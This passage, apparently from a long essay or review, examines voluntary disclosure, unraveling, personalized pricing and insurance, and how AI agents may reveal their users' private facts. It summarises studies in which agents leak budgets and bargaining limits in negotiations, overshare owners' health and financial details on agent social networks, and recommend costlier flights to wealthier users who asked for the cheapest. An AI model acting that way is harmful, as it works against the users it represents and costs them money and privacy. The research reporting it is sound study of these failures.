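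Yes-or-no decisions can stop unraveling even when the receiver reasons perfectly. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, analyze a seller's problem that also applies to a landlord. Suppose the landlord accepts any tenant whose expected type is at least 0.75. If every tenant above 0.5 proves only that they are above 0.5, the group averages 0.75 and the landlord accepts them all. Under full disclosure the landlord would accept only half as many. The best tenants gain nothing by proving more, because the landlord already accepts them.

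Titova and Zhang give two general conditions for such a pool to last. Nobody in it can do better by revealing everything, and the receiver's decision must be the best one for the group as a whole.

With more than two possible decisions, quite different types can end up in the same group. Suppose the landlord also offers a lease with a large deposit to tenants whose expected type is between 0.5 and 0.75, and tenants value it half as much as an ordinary lease. The best arrangement for tenants on average gives ordinary leases to types above 0.69 and types between 0.25 and 0.31, and leases with the deposit to types between 0.31 and 0.69. Those tenants who get ordinary leases would have to prove that their type lies in one of the two ranges for ordinary leases without showing which, and it is hard to imagine a credit report that could do this.

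Full disclosure is also a stable outcome in the landlord's market, and the one the landlord prefers. If the landlord reads "at least 0.5" as exactly 0.5, tenants above 0.75 will prove their full value and the pool will unravel. Landlords usually write the application form, so they have some power to bring about full disclosure.

### Norms against telling

A norm that makes disclosure embarrassing discourages it, much as a fee would. An applicant who volunteers good news may seem boastful, or may let down a group whose members have agreed not to share such news. Peppet cites a study of about 3,000 applicants to colleges that had made SAT scores optional. Women and African Americans were more likely than others to withhold their scores, even reasonably good ones. The researchers suggested that a norm against disclosure may have developed in these groups because members considered the test biased.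 This explanation is a hypothesis, because the data did not include applicants' reasons for withholding scores.

A norm, unlike a filing fee, depends for its strength on how many people follow it. If few tenants show their bank statements, a tenant who does so looks pushy. Once most tenants do, the embarrassment is gone, and *c* has fallen without any change in technology. A norm can therefore prevent unraveling for a long time and then collapse quickly.

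### How the obstacles combine

Bertomeu and colleagues treat the cost and deniability explanations as cases of one model. Each sender has a private cost of disclosure, which the receiver can't see. The sender discloses if their type minus this cost is at least what they would get by staying silent. If everyone has the same cost, this is Verrecchia's model. If the cost is zero for some people and infinite for the rest, it is Dye's, because having no evidence is equivalent to having an infinite cost of disclosure.

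The two obstacles together raise the threshold more than either does alone. With a cost of 0.1 and a quarter of senders lacking evidence, the same indifference calculation gives a threshold of about 44%, compared with 20% for the cost alone and 33% for deniability alone. If the cost falls to 0.01 and only 1% of senders lack evidence, the threshold falls to about 10%, and deniability accounts for nearly all of the remaining silence.

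People probably differ in how much they mind disclosure, so some who mind it a lot stay silent despite good records, and some who hardly mind it disclose poor ones. Bertomeu and colleagues tested this on 19,060 yearly observations of companies whose managers could issue an earnings forecast. Many managers forecast bad news, which neither of the older models allows. Smith suggests that managers may do this to build a reputation for candor or to avoid lawsuits.

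Measured in standard deviations of earnings, the estimated cost of disclosure averaged 1.77, with a standard deviation of 4.04. These figures imply that about a third of the companies had a negative cost, meaning that disclosure itself brought them some benefit. The estimated penalty for silence was only 0.11, which makes sense if silence can have many causes. But the estimates assume that a company's cost is unrelated to how good its news is, and this assumption can't be tested with the data. People who share personal records may also have very different costs from company managers.

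The paper also shows that when costs are low on average and follow a bell curve, greater variation in them leads to less disclosure. AI agents might reduce the variation as well as the average. An organized tenant can now find three years of rent receipts in minutes, while a disorganized one may need a weekend. If both had agents that could find the receipts immediately, a landlord could no longer blame a missing receipt on disorganization.

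### Permanent limits or a matter of technology

Those who expect agents to complete the unraveling think slow paperwork causes most of these obstacles. This is convincing for the effort that disclosure takes. An agent that cuts this effort from 0.1 to 0.01 removes nine tenths of the silence that the effort had caused.

On the other reading, *c* also includes a person's dislike of being known, which faster software does not reduce. A user who would give up 0.1 to keep a medical record private would still do so after installing an agent. But the agent might not take this into account. If the user asks only for the cheapest policy, the agent may act as though *c* were zero and disclose the record without weighing the user's loss of privacy. So this obstacle to unraveling lasts only if users can tell their agents how much they value privacy and the agents act on it.

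Norms raise a similar problem. They get much of their force from awkwardness between people, and a user avoids that awkwardness when an agent attaches a bank statement in the background. A developer could build a norm into the agent's default settings, but it would then depend on the developer's choice.

Yes-or-no decisions seem to be a more permanent limit on unraveling, since a tenant either gets the apartment or doesn't, but the landlord in the example had room for every acceptable tenant. When forty people apply for one apartment, the landlord wants the best of them, and a tenant of type 0.9 has reason to stand out from one of type 0.6. Agents that make it easy to apply everywhere would make such competition more common. They could also replace a fixed rent with a deposit or price tailored to each applicant, so that every small improvement in a record would save the applicant money.

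Of the limits on unraveling, deniability has the strongest case for being permanent. A cost of 0.01 shrinks the silent share of evidence holders to 2%. To have the same effect, the share of people without evidence would have to fall to about one in 2,400. In the population as a whole, that share would probably stay much higher, because logins expire, people move, banks close and some people don't use agents. However, a receiver can divide the population into groups. If an insurer can see that an applicant has a salaried job and a recent phone, the relevant *p* is the share of such people who lack records, which could be tiny. Deniability would then last longest for people who leave few records, who also lose most when a receiver treats silence as bad news.

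## The view that disclosure can leave users better off

The five job applicants earned 15 between them whether or not they showed their certificates, so disclosure made them no richer as a group. Some economists are more hopeful about disclosure in shopping, where the private fact is usually the most a buyer would pay. A buyer who proves the right part of that fact can sometimes get a lower price without raising anyone else's. An AI agent might therefore help its user by disclosing facts about them.

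In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2022) ask whether buyers benefit from controlling their own data when sellers can charge each of them a different price. In their model, the buyer first sends the seller a message, which may be vague but must be true. The seller then sets a price, which the buyer accepts or rejects. Ali and colleagues compare the result with uniform pricing, where every buyer pays the same price.

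### Facing a single seller

Suppose the product costs nothing to make and buyers' limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a price *p*, a share 1 − *p* of buyers will buy, so the seller earns *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at a price of 1/2. Half of the buyers then buy. Their limits average 3/4, so they gain an average of 1/4. Averaged over all buyers, the gain is 1/8 and the seller earns 1/4.

Simple evidence, which reveals the exact limit or nothing, can't leave any buyer better off than the uniform price of 1/2 does. Someone who reveals their limit pays that amount and gains nothing. Suppose the seller charged silent buyers 0.4. Everyone with a limit above 0.4 would then stay silent, and a seller who knew this would earn more by raising the price to 1/2. The seller therefore never charges silent buyers less than the uniform price, and may charge them as much as 1 if it takes silence to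 mean the highest limit. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman regard a choice between "track" and "do not track" as simple evidence.

Rich evidence changes the result. Suppose buyers with limits below 1/2 have a card that proves it, as a student card roughly does. The seller's best price is then 1/4 for cardholders and still 1/2 for everyone else. Buyers with limits between 1/4 and 1/2, who previously bought nothing, now buy at the lower price, and nobody faces a higher price than before.

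Finer proofs extend the discount. If each buyer proves only which band their limit falls in (1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4, and so on), the seller charges the lowest limit in each band, and every buyer buys. A higher price would lose too many sales. In the top band, for example, a price of 0.5 earns 0.5 per buyer, while 0.6 sells to only 80% of them and earns 0.48. The top band adds 1/8 to buyers' average gain, as it did under the uniform price. The next band has half as many buyers, each gaining half as much, so it adds 1/32. The one after that adds 1/128, and the series sums to 1/6.

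| What buyers prove | Buyers' average gain | Seller's profit per buyer | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.125 | 0.25 | 50% |
| That their limit is below 1/2, if it is | 0.156 | 0.313 | 75% |
| The band their limit is in | 0.167 | 0.333 | 100% |
| Their exact limit | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |

When limits are evenly spread, no other arrangement of ranges gives buyers more than 1/6 on average.

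The bands don't unravel, because the seller prices each one by its lowest member. The buyer with the lowest limit has the most reason to leave a band, but already pays no more than they would by revealing that limit exactly. A pool of job applicants, by contrast, broke up because its best member was paid only the average. A buyer with a limit of 0.55 also can't get a better price by proving an unexpected range. If this buyer proves a limit between 0.4 and 0.6, the seller assumes it is 0.6 and charges that. This skepticism keeps the buyers in their bands, although the same skepticism forces sellers of oranges to reveal their exact number.

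Discounts for students and retired people already work roughly like this. In the United States, people who receive food assistance can show their benefits card to get Amazon Prime at half price. A government or university vouches for the card, so the shop doesn't need to see a bank statement. The discount can work even if some cardholders are willing to pay a lot, as long as the seller has reason to charge the group less and no reason to charge everyone else more.

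However, the arrangement that is best for buyers on average may hurt some of them. In a variation on an example from the paper, 10 buyers would pay up to 3 dollars, 21 would pay up to 2 dollars, and 29 would pay up to 1 dollar. The seller's best uniform price is 2 dollars, which saves the first 10 buyers a dollar each. Suppose the other 50 all prove that their limit is at most 2 dollars. The seller earns more from them by charging 1 dollar than 2, so the 21 buyers with a 2 dollar limit save a dollar each. But the 10 buyers with a 3 dollar limit can't offer this proof, so they now pay 3 dollars and save nothing. Buyers' total savings rise from 10 dollars to 21, so a developer who set an agent's defaults to maximize its users' average savings would choose this arrangement.

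### When sellers compete

With two or more sellers, even simple evidence can help customers. Imagine two shops at opposite ends of a two-mile street, with customers spread evenly between them. The product costs the shops nothing, and each mile of travel costs a customer $1. Distance can also stand for taste, so a customer who lives beside a shop is like one who strongly prefers its brand. If the shops know nothing about individual customers, each charges $2.

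Suppose that a customer can prove her address to either shop without the other knowing. A customer who lives near the right-hand shop proves it to the left-hand shop and says nothing to the right-hand one. The left-hand shop cuts its price to zero to attract her. The right-hand shop correctly concludes from her silence that she lives nearby, but it also expects its rival to offer her the product for free, so its best price for silent customers is 1 dollar, half of what it charged before.

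At that price, customers who live within half a mile of a shop don't tell it their address. Someone who lives next door would pay up to 2 dollars to avoid walking to the other shop, but her shop can't tell her apart from someone half a mile away, so she pays 1 dollar. Customers in the middle of the street reveal their address to both shops, which then compete hard for them, so they pay between 0 and 1 dollar.

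The average price falls from 2 dollars to 75 cents. If everyone revealed their address to both shops, the average would be 1 dollar, and customers next door to a shop would still pay close to 2. Proofs of a range, like the bands above, would lower the average to about 67 cents. Everyone buys from the nearer shop in every case, so there are no new sales and the savings come out of the shops' profits. Customers therefore gain as a group, unlike the job applicants.

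Ali, Lewis and Vasserman extend the result to more than two firms and to other patterns of taste. For two firms, they show that customers do better on average than under uniform pricing in every outcome where customers buy from the nearer firm and a firm that receives an unexpected proof doesn't change its belief about what the customer told its rival. The result also requires tastes to be symmetric and not too irregular. It isn't guaranteed with a single seller.

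The customer must be able to tell different firms different things, and she can easily lose that ability. If a data broker sells her address to both shops, the nearer one can charge her according to how close she lives. An agent that sends the same standard profile to every seller would have the same effect. The rival must also be a realistic alternative. If travel is so expensive that no customer would go to the farther shop even for a free product, each shop is a monopolist for its own customers.

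The mechanism may also fail if customers mind disclosing even slightly. In a draft of the same paper, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2020) argued that competition would preserve the gains when customers mind the loss of privacy only slightly, but the two-shop example casts doubt on this. The customer on the right never visits the left-hand shop. She pays 1 dollar because the right-hand shop *assumes*, without being able to check, that she has told its rival where she lives. If she minds the effort or the loss of privacy, she does better not to tell the rival, since she pays the same dollar either way. Once all customers do this, the assumption is false and the right-hand shop has no reason to keep its price low. Agents might solve this problem if sellers knew that a popular agent always asked distant rivals for offers, because then the threat of a rival offer wouldn't depend on each customer's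 effort.

### From one good outcome to a wide range

Band pricing is one of many possible outcomes, and Ali, Kleiner and Zhang worked out the full range in *From Design to Disclosure*. Their benchmark is information design, in which the sender commits in advance to a rule about what the receiver will learn. One might expect senders who can't commit to do worse, because they will disclose whatever suits them once they know their own type.

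The paper's main theorem shows that voluntary disclosure can produce, almost exactly, any average payoffs that a committed sender and the receiver could reach. The theorem rests on three assumptions. The first is that nobody strictly gains by revealing everything. The second is that for every message, the receiver can suspect a type that no one able to send the message would benefit from being taken for. For a shopper, this is the type with the highest limit consistent with what she has proved. The third, a technical assumption, is that types vary continuously and small changes in the receiver's beliefs can be made without large changes in its response.

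When limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the theorem implies that buyers' average gain can be anything from 0 to just under 1/4. Buyers can always refuse, so they never gain less than 0. The seller can always ignore the messages and charge 1/2, so it earns at least 1/4, and the two sides together can't get more than 1/2. Without evidence, buyers would gain 1/8 on average, so the ability to prove things could nearly double their gain or eliminate it.

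Buyers can get more than the 1/6 they get from bands because this model lets them prove that the most they would pay lies in one of several separate ranges, without revealing which. Buyers who would pay a lot can then share a group with buyers who would pay much less. If ten people in a group would pay 2 dollars and ten would pay only 1, the seller earns 20 dollars at either price, so it loses nothing by charging 1.

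This works only if evidence can determine who joins the cheap group. Suppose twenty identical buyers would each pay at most 2 dollars and ten others at most 1 dollar. Buyers would do best if only ten of the twenty joined the cheap group, but all twenty would want to, and the seller would then charge everyone 2 dollars. If buyers' limits differ slightly, proofs of those limits can be used to admit some buyers with high limits and exclude others. Such proofs are possible in theory, but student cards and payslips can't distinguish between buyers that finely.

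Ali, Kleiner and Zhang also consider buyers who have a very slight preference for telling the whole truth when it doesn't affect what they pay. Buyers who would otherwise be priced out would then reveal the most they would pay, so every worthwhile sale would take place. The benefit could still be divided between buyers and seller in almost as many ways as before. AI agents trained to be forthcoming might have a similar preference. They would then complete more sales than people do, but their users might get none of the benefit.

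The abstract of the 2026 revision emphasizes that proof can strengthen a sender even when the receiver has the bargaining power. This is true of the outcomes that favor senders, but the theorem also covers outcomes in which having evidence leaves the sender worse off than having none. The sender's best outcomes can also disappear under different assumptions. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who announces one test, can secretly run more, and reports only the results it likes. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, and selective reporting would be worthwhile, the sender can no longer do as well as with full commitment. A seller might similarly suspect selective reporting by an agent that can search a user's files in many ways before choosing what to show.

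### Disclosure as a cure for failed bargains

Disclosure may also help AI agents reach deals that private information would otherwise prevent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, list private information among the main causes of failure when agents interact. A negotiator who doesn't know the other side's limit has to weigh the benefit of asking for more against the risk of refusal. Sometimes both sides ask for too much, and a deal that would have helped both falls through. The report cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof that efficient trade can't be guaranteed when a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private. More capable AI may not solve this problem, since it comes from the negotiators' incentives rather than a lack of skill.

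At the uniform price of 1/2, half of the buyers go without the product even though they all value it at more than its cost of zero, and a quarter of the possible gains from trade are lost. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving AI agents new ways to disclose and verify private information, and present unraveling as a reason to expect that rational agents would use them. They also point to devices proposed by DiGiovanni and Clifton that would release a fact only on agreed conditions.

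This argument is strongest where failure is a disaster for both sides, such as the war an inspection could have prevented, and much weaker for a shopper. Full disclosure to a monopolist recovers all the sales lost under a uniform price, but the seller takes the entire benefit, and buyers end up worse off than they were at that price. Unraveling also can't be relied on to make people reveal their bargaining limits, since the classic papers Hammond and colleagues cite for it are about sellers who want to prove their goods are better.

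AI agents also don't necessarily use full information well, as the failed trades in Erdogan and colleagues' simulated auctions showed. Like band pricing, that result supports partial disclosure, and it is evidence against the idea that more information will always save a deal that would otherwise fail.

Elsewhere in their report, Hammond and colleagues warn that privacy losses add up when several AI systems deal with the same person, even if each system meets its own privacy guarantee. They don't connect this warning with their case for disclosure. If a user's agent proves one small fact to each of forty sellers, the losses could add up in the same way, particularly if the sellers share what they learn.

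### Who chooses the outcome

The theory allows buyers to gain anything from 0 to nearly 1/4, so it can't predict whether agents will help them. Much depends on who decides what buyers can prove and on how sellers interpret what buyers disclose. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman suggest that government agencies, private intermediaries or sellers could steer a market toward a good outcome by choosing which messages to offer, but acknowledge that these parties may not want what is best for consumers.

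A monopolist earns 1/3 from bands and 1/2 from exact figures, so if it designs the form, it will ask for the exact figure. One buyer's agent can't impose bands on its own, because a seller who isn't used to them will assume the highest limit in whatever range it receives. Many agents would have to use the same bands, and sellers would have to learn what each band meant. A large developer or a standards body could arrange this more easily than millions of separate shoppers.

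Default settings also matter. Suppose buyers have only simple evidence, and keeping it private takes a little effort, such as switching off a setting. With a single seller, the only equilibrium is then full disclosure. Among any group of silent buyers, some would gain less from silence than the effort of opting out, so they would disclose. The seller would then raise the price for the rest, and more would disclose until nobody stayed silent. If disclosing takes effort instead, everyone stays silent and pays the uniform price. An agent that shares its user's data by default could therefore make a monopolist's customers worse off, even if opting out takes only one click.

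### Insurance against being a bad risk

In the shopping examples, disclosure helps because the seller makes sales it would otherwise have missed or because rivals cut their prices. Neither has to happen in insurance, where disclosure can destroy something people would have paid for.

Suppose everyone could lose $10,000, half of them with a 1% chance and the other half with a 9% chance. If insurers can't tell the two groups apart and everyone buys full cover, a premium of $500 pays for the expected losses. If everyone's risk becomes known, competing insurers charge one group $100 and the other $900. The average premium is still $500, but a person who doesn't yet know which group they belong to now has an even chance of paying $100 or $900, and most people would rather pay $500 for certain.

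Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described in 1971 how information that arrives too early can remove the chance to insure against what it reveals. People in the example can still insure against the loss, but no longer against being a bad risk. The harm is easy to overlook because, by the time anyone discloses, the low-risk people know they are low-risk and are glad to pay 100 dollars. Their certificates are ordinary records, so the unraveling argument fully applies to them.

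The opposing argument is that the 500-dollar premium may not last. People whose expected loss is only 100 dollars might go without insurance, which would raise the premium for those who remain. Disclosure would then bring low-risk people back into the market by lowering their premiums. It might also encourage people to reduce risks they can control, such as speeding. The case against disclosure is therefore strongest for risks that people can't change, in markets where nearly everyone would buy insurance anyway.

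Ali, Kleiner and Zhang find that disclosure to a single insurer can turn out well or badly for customers. If customers can prove part of the truth, for example that a genetic test gave one of several results, they may do about as well as under the best rule they could have committed to beforehand. But there may also be an equilibrium where they have to reveal everything, and they might then be better off if disclosure were banned.

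### Privacy that has no price in the model

In these models, a shopper cares about what the seller knows only because it affects the price she pays, so a low price fully compensates her for any disclosure.

Band pricing by a monopolist breaks down if disclosure has even a slight cost. The buyer with the lowest limit in each band pays exactly that limit and gains nothing, so any cost makes that buyer prefer silence. The seller then has no reason to keep the price so low for those who remain, and the buyers with the next-lowest limits leave too. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman show that this continues until everyone is silent and pays the uniform price. They suggest that an intermediary able to disclose for consumers at no cost could therefore be important.

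An AI agent seems to be such an intermediary, but it removes only the effort of disclosure, not the user's dislike of being known. Bands raise buyers' average gain by 1/24, from 1/8 to 1/6, or about 4% of the highest limit. If buyers would on average give up more than that to keep the seller from knowing their band, the lower prices don't make up for the lost privacy. People who disclosed for themselves would notice this and stay silent, but agents that considered only prices would keep disclosing their users' bands and leave them worse off.

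A shopper's disclosure to one seller may also affect her elsewhere. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman note that consumers may worry about information reaching other markets, and conclude that control within one market must be paired with data protection across markets. Proof of a low income might get her a cheaper subscription today but count against her when she applies for a loan. The published analysis also covers a seller who already holds some data about the buyer, such as past purchases, and rich evidence can still help her in that case. But she has to know what the seller knows to choose the right proof, and a shopper whose agent has dealt with dozens of companies may not know this.

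## The view that agents leak facts nobody chose to disclose

On another view of AI agents, decisions to disclose, such as a shopper's choice to prove a price band or a driver's choice to show a clean record, matter less than economists suppose, because delegation itself gives facts away. People have to tell an agent about themselves to get useful help, and the agent may then leak those facts, without anyone deciding to disclose them, through a stray remark or the way it shops. If a seller can already tell a buyer's price limit from the conversation, it hardly matters whether the buyer would have chosen to prove it.

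### Shopping in character

Alavi and Nozari had an AI agent shop for wireless headphones by talking to an AI seller for up to four turns. The seller stocked five models priced from $49.99 to $399.99. Half of the buying agents received a description of their customer and no dollar figure. The customers included a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters" and an audiophile who had spent thousands of dollars on equipment at home. The other half received only a maximum budget, with strict orders to keep it confidential. Alavi and Nozari ran 60 dialogues for each of six target values, from $50 to $500, under each kind of instruction, for a total of 720.

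A separate model then read each transcript, without seeing the store's catalog, and estimated the most the customer would pay. The table shows its average estimates, including those from two variations on the profile condition. The slope is the average rise in the estimate for each extra dollar in the target.

| Target | Customer profile | Profile, persona cues cut from transcript | Profile without financial words | Confidential budget |
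|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $142 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $130 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $171 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $215 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $236 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $520 | $222 |
| Slope | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.21 |

With profiles, the model's estimate rose by a dollar for each dollar increase in the target. With confidential budgets, it rose by only 21 cents per dollar, and the model estimated that a customer with $500 to spend would pay $222.

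Phrases such as "tight budget" might have given the customers away, so Alavi and Nozari rewrote the profiles without any financial vocabulary, but the slope fell only to 0.85. In the other variation, they kept the original dialogues but had a model cut everything that identified the customer, such as jobs, hobbies, possessions and money worries. The slope was still 0.93, because the dialogues still showed how each agent shopped. The student's agent had weighed a $40 difference between two models at length. The audiophile's agent had asked about driver impedance and had not objected to a price of $399.99. Alavi and Nozari use the term "role coherence" to mean that an agent representing a certain kind of customer behaves as that customer would.

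An instruction to keep quiet rules out particular statements. An agent can hide a $200 budget by never mentioning the figure, but a customer profile has no single figure to leave out. The information lies in the pattern of the agent's questions, comparisons and reactions to prices, which are part of the job the customer delegated. To hide that pattern, the agent would have to shop for the student exactly as it would for the audiophile, asking about features the student doesn't need and showing interest in headphones the student can't afford. That would make it a worse shopper, and telling it to be discreet doesn't remove the conflict between hiding the profile and shopping well.

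The experiment supports this argument but doesn't prove it. Alavi and Nozari never told an agent with a profile to be discreet. They cut words from finished dialogues instead, but an agent told to be discreet might have asked different questions from the start. The two main conditions also differed in two ways, because the agents with budgets were given a number instead of a profile and were also told to hide that number. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part, and the researchers invented the customers and assigned their target values. The slope of 1.00 therefore shows that a model can recover what the researchers thought such a customer would pay, but real graduate students vary, and some would spend $300 on headphones.

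Individual estimates were also rough. Only 58% fell within 25% of the target, and three different descriptions of a $300 customer led to average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. A seller could still use such estimates, since sorting customers into a few price tiers doesn't require exact figures. But to avoid losing sales, a monopolist would have to set prices somewhat lower than if it knew each customer's limit exactly.

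### Offers and clicks

The way an agent bargains can also reveal private facts about its user. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, describes a customer whose agent can pay up to $3,000 for health insurance. Cryptography hides this limit from the insurer, but the insurer can still work it out from what the agent offers, how quickly it concedes and how long it takes to reply. Rani therefore proposes randomizing how the agent bargains.

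On shopping websites, agents leak facts largely through clicks. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) sent agents to the live Amazon and eBay sites with requests that mixed relevant and irrelevant facts. For example, a user who needs glucose test strips might also have mentioned a divorce. The agent can reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on a product for divorce parties. On Amazon, agents that ran GPT-4o in a framework called Browser-Use openly revealed irrelevant facts 905 times through clicks and other actions, and 182 times through typing. On eBay, the pattern reversed, with the same combination doing so 28 times through actions and 58 times through typing.

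In a small test with 13 invented shoppers, Roh and colleagues told the agent not to use irrelevant information, but oversharing rose from 58.9% to 86.0%, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to that information. Deleting the irrelevant facts before the agent saw them was more promising, and raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points. Deletion can hide a divorce that is irrelevant to buying test strips, but not the student's tight budget, because the agent needs that fact to choose the headphones.

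### The price of one sentence

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured what a leak costs the user. Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, contains 1,764 negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills, deposits and secondhand sales. The agent knows the worst terms its user will accept and various private facts. A script plays the other side, so every agent faces the same opponent. If the agent reveals its user's limit, the script offers exactly that amount and does not improve on it.

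Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 1,435 of these negotiations. Agents revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of them, depending on the model. In one case, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165 but added that the customer would file a complaint if the credit was below $145, and the deal closed at $145.

Liu scores a deal 0 if it only just meets the user's limit and 1 if it matches the best terms a faithful agent could get. A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70, but its average fell to zero when it also stated its limit in a single sentence. Liu then added such a sentence to the first message of agents based on two AI models. In negotiations where both versions reached a deal and the original agent had not revealed the limit, the score fell by 0.30 for one model and 0.32 for the other. These are worst-case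 figures, because the scripted counterparty exploits every leak it detects. Liu notes that today's AI counterparties often fail to exploit a limit they know.

In these negotiations, the secret is the user's bargaining limit. A competent agent would hide it whether it was high or low, so unraveling need not begin. An agent that reveals the limit has made a mistake that harms its user.

Accidental leaks also affect other people differently from deliberate disclosures, because an agent that leaks facts by accident may reveal bad ones as readily as good ones. If the five job applicants' agents leaked their certificates at random, the applicants whose certificates stayed private would still be worth 3 on average, so the employer would have no reason to pay them less.

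Leaks can even make silence look better. In the earlier deniability model, a tenth of people have no evidence, and the bottom 24% of evidence holders choose to stay silent. If agents leak the records of half of those who choose silence, the silent group contains fewer people with poor records. Its average therefore rises, and the threshold for staying silent rises from 24% to 30%. But only half of that 30% stay hidden, so the share of evidence holders who choose silence and keep their privacy falls from 24% to 15%.

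### Leaks that spread

Agents already reveal personal facts outside the laboratory. Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a social network on which only AI agents post. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, studied 10,659 agents from its first week whose owners had linked their Twitter accounts. Of these agents, 34.6% had revealed personal information about their owners that was not in the agents' public profiles, including details of their jobs, health and finances. An AI model identified the leaks, so the exact share is uncertain. Agents that resembled their owners more closely in topics, values, mood and style leaked slightly more often. Nobody was bargaining on Moltbook, and the owners had no obvious reason to want these facts made public.

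Agents may also copy one another's leaks. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, simulated a similar network of 2,533 agents, each with an invented owner and roughly 97 private facts about that person. Over 25 simulated days, the agents wrote about 111,000 posts and replies, of which about 2,500 leaked private information. Replies leaked 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had leaked, and 1.6% when it had not.

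Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa attribute this difference to social pressure. Some of it probably comes from the topic, since neighboring replies share one and leak rates ranged from under 2% in technical communities to over 16% in one for introductions. If agents do imitate each other, a norm against disclosure could break down among them much as it can among people, even if nobody infers anything from silence.

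In a further test, single agents posted on frozen copies of the network, most of which contained planted posts that made oversharing look normal. An instruction not to disclose private information cut GPT-5's leaking messages from 2,296 to 482, but cut GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102. With some models, then, such an instruction can greatly reduce leaks of facts that leak only if an agent states them.

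### Agents that use the facts against their users

A private fact can also cost users money before any seller learns it. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI models access to the profiles and emails of invented users. The models recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programs from fixed lists with fixed prices. The users made identical requests, but eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to the wealthier ones. The gap was largest with Claude Opus 4.8, averaging $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance.

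Richer travelers may well prefer better seats, so the gap alone doesn't prove anyone was harmed. The harm is clearer when the user asks for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A numeric price cap brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

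The headphone experiment also suggests that users are safer giving an agent a number than a description of themselves, although the number gives the agent less information about what they want. Sellers can learn about users from an agent's choices too, as when an airline sees an agent choose a $601 ticket over a $91 one.

Leakage could be more serious where the fact is a record that the user has good reason to withhold. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cancer survivor in a country where survivors have the right not to declare a past diagnosis to insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot about a fear that the cancer will return, and later asks it to help with an insurance form. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant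 as a higher risk. The applicant has not declared the diagnosis but is no longer in the same risk pool as people who never had cancer.

### Whether users would catch the leaks

Users could guard against such leaks by reading what their agents write before it is sent. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested this safeguard with 300 people. Each wrote a message, such as an update for colleagues or a reply to a parent, then compared it with an AI agent's draft. The researchers picked drafts containing sensitive information, such as the user's financial hardships, but did not mention privacy until participants had made their choice.

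48% of participants preferred the agent's draft or thought both were good. The rate of disclosures that participants later rated as harmful was 15.7% in their own messages. It would have risen to 38.4% if only those who strictly preferred the agent's draft had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had sent it too. Many participants judged the drafts on tone and wording. Because every draft contained a leak, the study measures how often people miss leaks but doesn't measure how often agents produce them.

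People can put effort into checking and still miss a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a programming study, 36 participants ran tests and inspected AI agents' work but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A shopper would find it even harder to catch the leak in the headphone dialogues, because it is spread over the whole conversation and deleting any one sentence would not remove it.

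People want limits on what agents share. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 169 participants to judge versions of a message that varied in how detailed they were and how easily they identified someone. Participants were less tolerant of identifying information when an AI agent would send the message than when a person would. A limit on identifying information might work for conversations between friends, but a landlord or insurer usually has to know who the applicant is.

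### Whether better models will leak less

One objection is that leakage is a defect that developers can fix. An agent that never leaked anything would still have an incentive to disclose a good record.

The evidence is mixed on whether leakage shrinks as models improve. Of the models Liu tested, the two with the highest overall scores revealed the limit in only 2% and 6% of negotiations. That is partly because the overall score counts revealing the limit as a failure. Liu also found no significant effect of model size. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) found the opposite tendency in 4,410 dialogues between agents. Among seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, the more capable ones leaked more, and none combined high capability with low leakage.

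Newer models leak too. *AgentCIScope* (2026) reports that, across 936 tasks, agents based on GPT-6 Astra leaked private information 45.0% of the time and agents based on Grok 4.6 did so 88.1% of the time. When the agents attempted each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose to 54.1% and 95.7%, respectively. Both completed more than 95% of the tasks, so skill alone has evidently not ended leakage. But their leak rates differed by a factor of almost two despite their nearly equal skill, which suggests that developers have some control over leakage.

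How far they can reduce it probably depends on the kind of fact. An agent can learn not to state a diagnosis or a budget in dollars, and the fall in GPT-5's leaks shows how much a plain instruction can achieve. Behavior that reveals a fact is harder to remove, because a better agent may represent its customer more faithfully and so give more away.

Fewer leaks would also change what silence implies. In the deniability example, ending the leaks would raise the share of evidence holders who stay hidden from 15% to 24%. But the pay for staying silent would fall from 0.30 to 0.24, because the silent group would then include people whose poor records agents used to leak.

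## Laboratory tests: do people read silence as bad news?

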